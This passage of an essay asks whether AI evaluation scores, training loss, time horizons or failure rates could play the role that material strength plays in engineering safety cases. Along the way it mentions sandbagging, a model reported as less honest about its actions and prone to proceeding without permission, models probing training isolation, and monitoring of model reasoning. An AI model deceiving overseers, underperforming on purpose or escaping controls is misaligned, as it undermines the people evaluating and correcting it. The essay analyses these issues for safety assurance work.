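Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem texts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Those problems account for 6.2 points of its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Older models may have solved some of the same problems, so this doesn't show that the whole rise came from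 memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a review by engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks, or at least 14.4 points using the engineers' figure.

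Models can pass a broken task when its tests are too lenient or when they already have the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the coding benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Faulty questions may do little harm to a ranking if they affect all models alike, but they do more harm to a reference value because a safety argument depends on the number itself. If evaluators keep every answer, they can at least remove the bad questions later and recalculate old scores, as a materials analyst can with individual coupon results.

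### Better error bars

Scores need error bars, and the simplest formula often makes them too narrow because related questions count for less than independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average over all n questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

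Asking each question several times also reduces the variance of the average score. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, five answers per question reduce the variance by 53% and ten by 60%. More answers can't reduce it by more than 67%, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen. This fits the levelling-off after five attempts in the agent tests.

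Some evaluators instead set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Miller advises against it. A model that would otherwise get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time will then always get it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time will always get it wrong. This removes the randomness in the answers but increases the variation between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce. In Miller's example, that variation triples. Results also vary at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

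When two sets of results use the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question:

error of the difference = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the scores. The British and American results on GSM8K had standard errors of about 0.6 and 0.5 points. Treated as independent, their 1.6-point gap is about two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, which seems low for the same model on the same questions, it is nearly three. So even after debugging, the two institutes' procedures probably still differed in some way that mattered.

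Hierarchical models extend the composites handbook's treatment of batches. Seah and colleagues used one from AISI's HiBayES framework, in which each task has its own success probability and the probabilities for tasks from the same benchmark share a distribution, so results from other tasks can improve the estimates for tasks with few results. They found no significant effect from changing the agents' prompts. This is weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because one model's average success rate on a benchmark fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of the new prompts.

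*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, recommends a similar kind of statistical model. NIST's *New Report* summarises the paper's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has to allow for the choice of questions. Keller and colleagues tried their method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Its estimates of each question's difficulty can also help to identify faulty questions.

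A reference value for use beyond the test needs generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of questions that the test represents. The formulas for it treat the test questions as a random sample from that population, but SWE-bench's problems all came from 12 Python projects that were not chosen at random from the world's programming work.

### What error bars can't repair

Error bars describe how much a score would vary if everything else about the test stayed the same. Singapore's first GSM8K result would have had a 95% interval of roughly 88.3% to 91.5%, which excludes the 96.2% the same team reported after fixing its code. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours also excludes both of the other estimates. No formula applied to the scores alone will reveal a bad answer extractor, a memorised solution or a model that behaves better because it recognises the test.

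Analysts could treat the choice of laboratory as one more source of random variation. With only three laboratories, and assuming their scores are normally distributed, the SQuAD 2.0 results give a T90 of about 49, far below all three scores. The debugged GSM8K results give about 90, so using one fixed procedure improves a published value much more than allowing for every procedure someone might choose.

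The network's 2026 guidance lists much of what such a procedure would have to record, including the model version, code, prompts, settings and scoring rules. It also lists the company running the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may store the weights less precisely or set a lower limit on text length.

The guidance suggests catching such problems by comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others. This will catch a badly installed model, but laboratories that look for errors only when they disagree with the developer will tend to reproduce the developer's mistakes. A safer check would be to run an open-weight model, stored as a fixed file, for which several laboratories had independently obtained the same score.

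The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. A failure rate for a safety case would have to come mainly from those kinds of test, so laboratories would still have to agree on a standard method for them before anyone could publish the rate as a reference value.

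## Which property of a trained model could do the work that strength does?

Strength is worth measuring because engineers can use it to work out whether a part will break. A number can be useless in a safety argument even if laboratories agree on it. For example, they could agree on the average length of a model's answers to three decimal places without learning anything about whether the model is safe.

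### What strength does in a design argument

Strength has five features that make this possible:

- **Its definition doesn't depend on any one product.** A coupon test gives the strength of a laminate, whether the laminate ends up in a wing or a boat.
- **Engineers can compare it with a demand.** Strength and stress have the same units, so dividing one by the other gives a margin.
- **Falling short means failure.** A part breaks if the stress exceeds its strength and holds if it doesn't.
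- **It is stable under a controlled process.** Next year's sheet will be about as strong as this year's if the mill changes nothing.
- **It supports prediction in new designs.** Engineers can calculate whether a part will hold before anyone has built it.

The link to failure is essential, because without it even a precise number has no bearing on safety. Stability is also essential, because without it the number describes only the items a laboratory has already tested. Other companies can use a published value only if its definition fits many products and it predicts how new ones will behave. A developer that tests every model it releases could do without those last two features.

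It is convenient, but not necessary, for the property to be measured on the same scale as the demand. A developer that knows a failure rate can multiply it by the number of uses and compare the result with the number of failures it will accept. But each test then gives only a pass or a failure, which is why rare failures take so many tests to measure.

The property also has to suit the argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish arguments that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, and that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. (They add deference to credible AI advisers, for much more powerful systems.) Four properties seem worth considering:

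| Property | The "load" to compare it with | Argument it might support |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The loss at which dangerous abilities appear | Inability |
| Task time horizon | The length of a dangerous task | Inability |
| Rate of a specified failure | The number of uses and the failures people will accept | Trustworthiness |
| Effort needed to cause misbehaviour | The effort attackers will spend | Control or trustworthiness |

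### Training loss and scaling laws

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and higher probabilities would give a lower loss.

Loss falls so regularly as models and data sets grow that researchers describe it with a formula, called a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

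loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to a series of training runs. If a is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as large a middle term. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If b is also 0.3 and the developer divides the compute between N and D in the best way, a hundred times as much compute halves the part of the loss above E.

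OpenAI used this regularity to predict the loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from much smaller training runs. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's claim that its methods had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales". Loss can therefore be predicted well for a new design, at least when that design is a larger version of the old one.

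It is also stable under a controlled process, though the control has to be strict. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. So trying sixteen combinations at 4 million parameters gives about the same chance of finding one that good as trying four at 134 million, about 73%.

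### From loss to particular abilities

The link from loss to failure is much weaker, because a safety argument concerns particular abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues studied why loss predicts scores on multiple-choice tests so poorly. A program computes such a score in steps:

1. Find the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answers on offer.
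4. Count the question as correct if the correct answer has the highest probability.

For about 90% of the questions on one science test, the result of the first step had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. After the third step, this was true of only 40%, and the last step weakened the relationship further. Wrong answers cause this weakening. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability but chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

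Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, were very noisy or showed no trend. Details of the experiment also affected the trend. On a test of common sense, scores improved steadily in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, even though both included models trained on the same collection of text.

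However, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. They checked this on models with up to 17 billion parameters. This suggests that abilities can be predictable when a developer keeps its training recipe steady, but it doesn't support using loss, because their method predicts accuracy directly from the training budget and does so better than a method that goes through loss. Their method also needs small models that already show some of the ability, so a developer couldn't use it to predict an ability that no small model has.

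Loss might still show that two models are alike. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. That would be useful for an equivalency test within one recipe. But in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the training error of 80 runs followed one smooth curve while their performance on a test fell into two groups.

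### A limit on loss

OpenAI nevertheless wants developers to use loss as a shared safety metric. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on OpenAI's own computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% across these models.

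Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also says it was not clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the losses where they did. Nobody can say what loss a dangerous task requires until a model has done it, so loss can't be compared with a requirement the way strength is compared with a load.

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from training after pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time by teaching models to reason. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal, along with the difficulty of comparing companies. Most companies don't use OpenAI's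 tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or have its permission to use the same test data. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had permission, so it could report a directly comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

The best argument for a limit is that it doesn't require anyone to foresee the abilities. Tomblin and colleagues advise against using a laminate above its tested temperature for the same reason. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds based on loss together with other evaluations, and says developers should have to show that they can monitor their models before passing the first threshold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no value or date for that limit. Loss used this way is an operating limit rather than a strength. Crossing the limit is a reason to stop and test,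 but staying within it doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Time horizon and the length of a dangerous task

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, does have a natural counterpart to load, which is the time a skilled person would take to plan and carry out a particular attack. A developer can ask experts to estimate that time, then compare it with the model's horizon. If the attack would take far longer than the horizon, the developer has an argument that the model couldn't carry it out.

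The margin between a model's horizon and the length of an attack has to be very large. Suppose the model has a horizon of 10 hours, the attack takes a skilled person 400 hours, and the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. The odds are then 1 to 40, or a 2.4% chance of success per attempt, and 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. For the chance per attempt to fall to one in a million, the attack would have to take ten million hours. The odds might fall faster in reality, but no test of ordinary size could check success rates that low.

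The margin also shrinks with each new model. At the rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, new models would use up a forty-fold margin in about 25 months.

Another approach matches strength and stress more closely. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates what tasks demand and what models can do on the same scales. As *Scales++* (2025) describes the method, GPT-4o uses 18 rubrics to rate each task from 0 to 5 on demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A model whose ability is at level 3 will probably fail a task that demands level 5. The ratings don't depend on which models take the test, and a predictor built on them did well on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. There is therefore better evidence that this approach can predict performance in new designs than there is for the time horizon.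 A developer would still have to show that a dangerous task demands level 5, and that the model couldn't get the knowledge it lacks by looking it up or asking its user.

Every argument from inability has a further weakness that strength doesn't share. Many mistakes in a coupon test, such as gripping the coupon badly, make the material look weaker than it is, so the designer errs on the safe side. Mistakes in an ability test, such as poor prompts, a small token budget or a crude harness, usually make the model look less capable than it is, so the developer may wrongly conclude that it is safe. A model can also cause this error by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the abilities for which the company still lacked mature tests.

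Developers can no longer make some of these arguments for the leading models. Astra, for example, has already reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber capabilities. Measuring Astra's ability accurately would help OpenAI choose safeguards, but it couldn't show that Astra will behave well.

### Can a measure of ability support a claim about behaviour?

It can in one direction, since a model can't do what it is unable to do. For a harmful act that the model would have to start by itself,

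rate of harm = chance of attempting it × chance of succeeding if it does

If a model attempts an attack in one task in 1,000 and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the rate of harm is one in 10,000 tasks. If a new version attempts attacks just as often but always succeeds, the rate is ten times as high without any change in the model's tendencies. The success rate therefore limits the harm when it is low, but it doesn't show how often the model will attempt an attack.

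*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it evidently expected that one pretrained model, with one pretraining loss, could lead to both acceptable and unacceptable products.

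A failure rate measures failure directly, which no measure of ability can do, but the rate depends heavily on what people ask the model to do. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 ordinary conversations and once in 1,000 long tasks that it carries out alone. A product with 1% long tasks would fail about twice in 100,000 uses, and one with 50% long tasks would fail about 50 times. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of use would let other companies calculate the rate for their own mix, much as engineers adjust an allowable for a particular part.

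That calculation works only for kinds of use that someone has tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". For a general-purpose model, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), that context will often be widespread deployment, with many people using it in open-ended ways. No list of those uses could be complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work in a new way, on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

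The effort needed to make a model misbehave also concerns behaviour, and it can be measured in hours. If a skilled attacker needs 200 hours to get dangerous instructions from a model and few attackers will spend more than 20, the model has a tenfold margin. But the measured value drops whenever someone publishes a better attack, even if the model hasn't changed, so effort fails the requirement of stability. It also doesn't cover misbehaviour that nobody is trying to cause. Effort is useful for measuring how well a service resists misuse on a given date, but it is poorly suited to a handbook.

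Of the four properties, the failure rate is the best candidate to replace strength in an argument about behaviour. It has the required link to failure, and controlled training might give it some stability. However, it is weak at prediction in new designs, which is the main purpose of a published value.

### Is AI science too immature for this?

A sceptic could conclude that developers shouldn't be making such arguments yet. Aircraft engineers understand why a strap breaks, but nobody can derive a model's behaviour from its training, and models' new abilities have repeatedly surprised their developers. A formal safety case might therefore only make a guess look rigorous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports a similar criticism from other industries, where an adequate case is very difficult to produce or to review effectively.

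OpenAI partly agrees in its September 2026 guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes. The guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of ability.

One reply is that engineers didn't wait for a mature science either. The metals handbook was thirty years old before anyone set out its statistical procedures in one place. Safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed rules didn't make developers examine their systems thoroughly. A company without a safety case still has to decide whether to release its model, but it does so without a written argument that others can check.

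The comparison has limits, since engineers in the 1930s could already calculate stresses and break a complete wing to check the result. The sceptic seems right that no present measurement of a model deserves the trust designers place in an A-basis value. But that objection is to a published number, and it doesn't rule out narrower arguments, such as that a small model is too weak to help with a particular attack.

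### Can experience and statistics be enough?

Developers might not need to understand their models if they have enough evidence of how the models behave. If a chatbot had a billion independent uses in a week and no failures, that record would support an upper bound of three failures per billion uses, without any theory of how the model works. The FAA likewise considers service experience when it decides whether to approve older S-basis values. Real use also reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures in its long-running model, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It cites the episode as support for releasing models in stages.

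This works well for frequent, mild failures that people notice. It works badly for catastrophes, because the evidence arrives only after the developer has taken the risk. The bound also holds only if somebody would recognise a failure among a billion responses. Developers replace their models so often that much of the evidence concerns models they no longer offer, which again raises the question of what carries over from one model to the next.

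### Should assurance rest on the surrounding system?

The alternative is to make the safety argument depend as little as possible on the model. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical computer systems, favour this approach in papers such as *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. It suits the general method in their *Assurance 2.0* (2020), where they want the steps in a safety argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if a computer has no connection to the internet, it follows that it can't attack a website, and engineers can check the premise without understanding the model. Testing the model's responses doesn't support this kind of step, because even a million good responses don't guarantee that the next one will be good.

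*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) makes the related point that safety is mostly meaningful for a whole system, although a component's measured properties can be relevant to it. For example, a model's wrong answer does no harm if the surrounding software discards it.

OpenAI now relies on this kind of argument during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models then try to break out of that isolation.

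In this argument the model supplies the load, and the isolation has to be strong enough to withstand it. Measures of ability are more useful here, because a developer needs to know how large that load could be. They have to be upper bounds, so underestimating a model's ability is still the dangerous mistake. A barrier that holds against today's best models may fail against their successors, which can find weaknesses that earlier models could not.

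Isolation also becomes less practical once customers use the model, since an assistant with no access to other systems can't do much work. OpenAI says that alignment and controls around the model matter more as its access grows. One of those controls is monitoring, which depends partly on how much the model's written reasoning and actions reveal about its intentions. How much they reveal is again a property of the model, and it can get worse from one version to the next, as it did between Sol and Astra.
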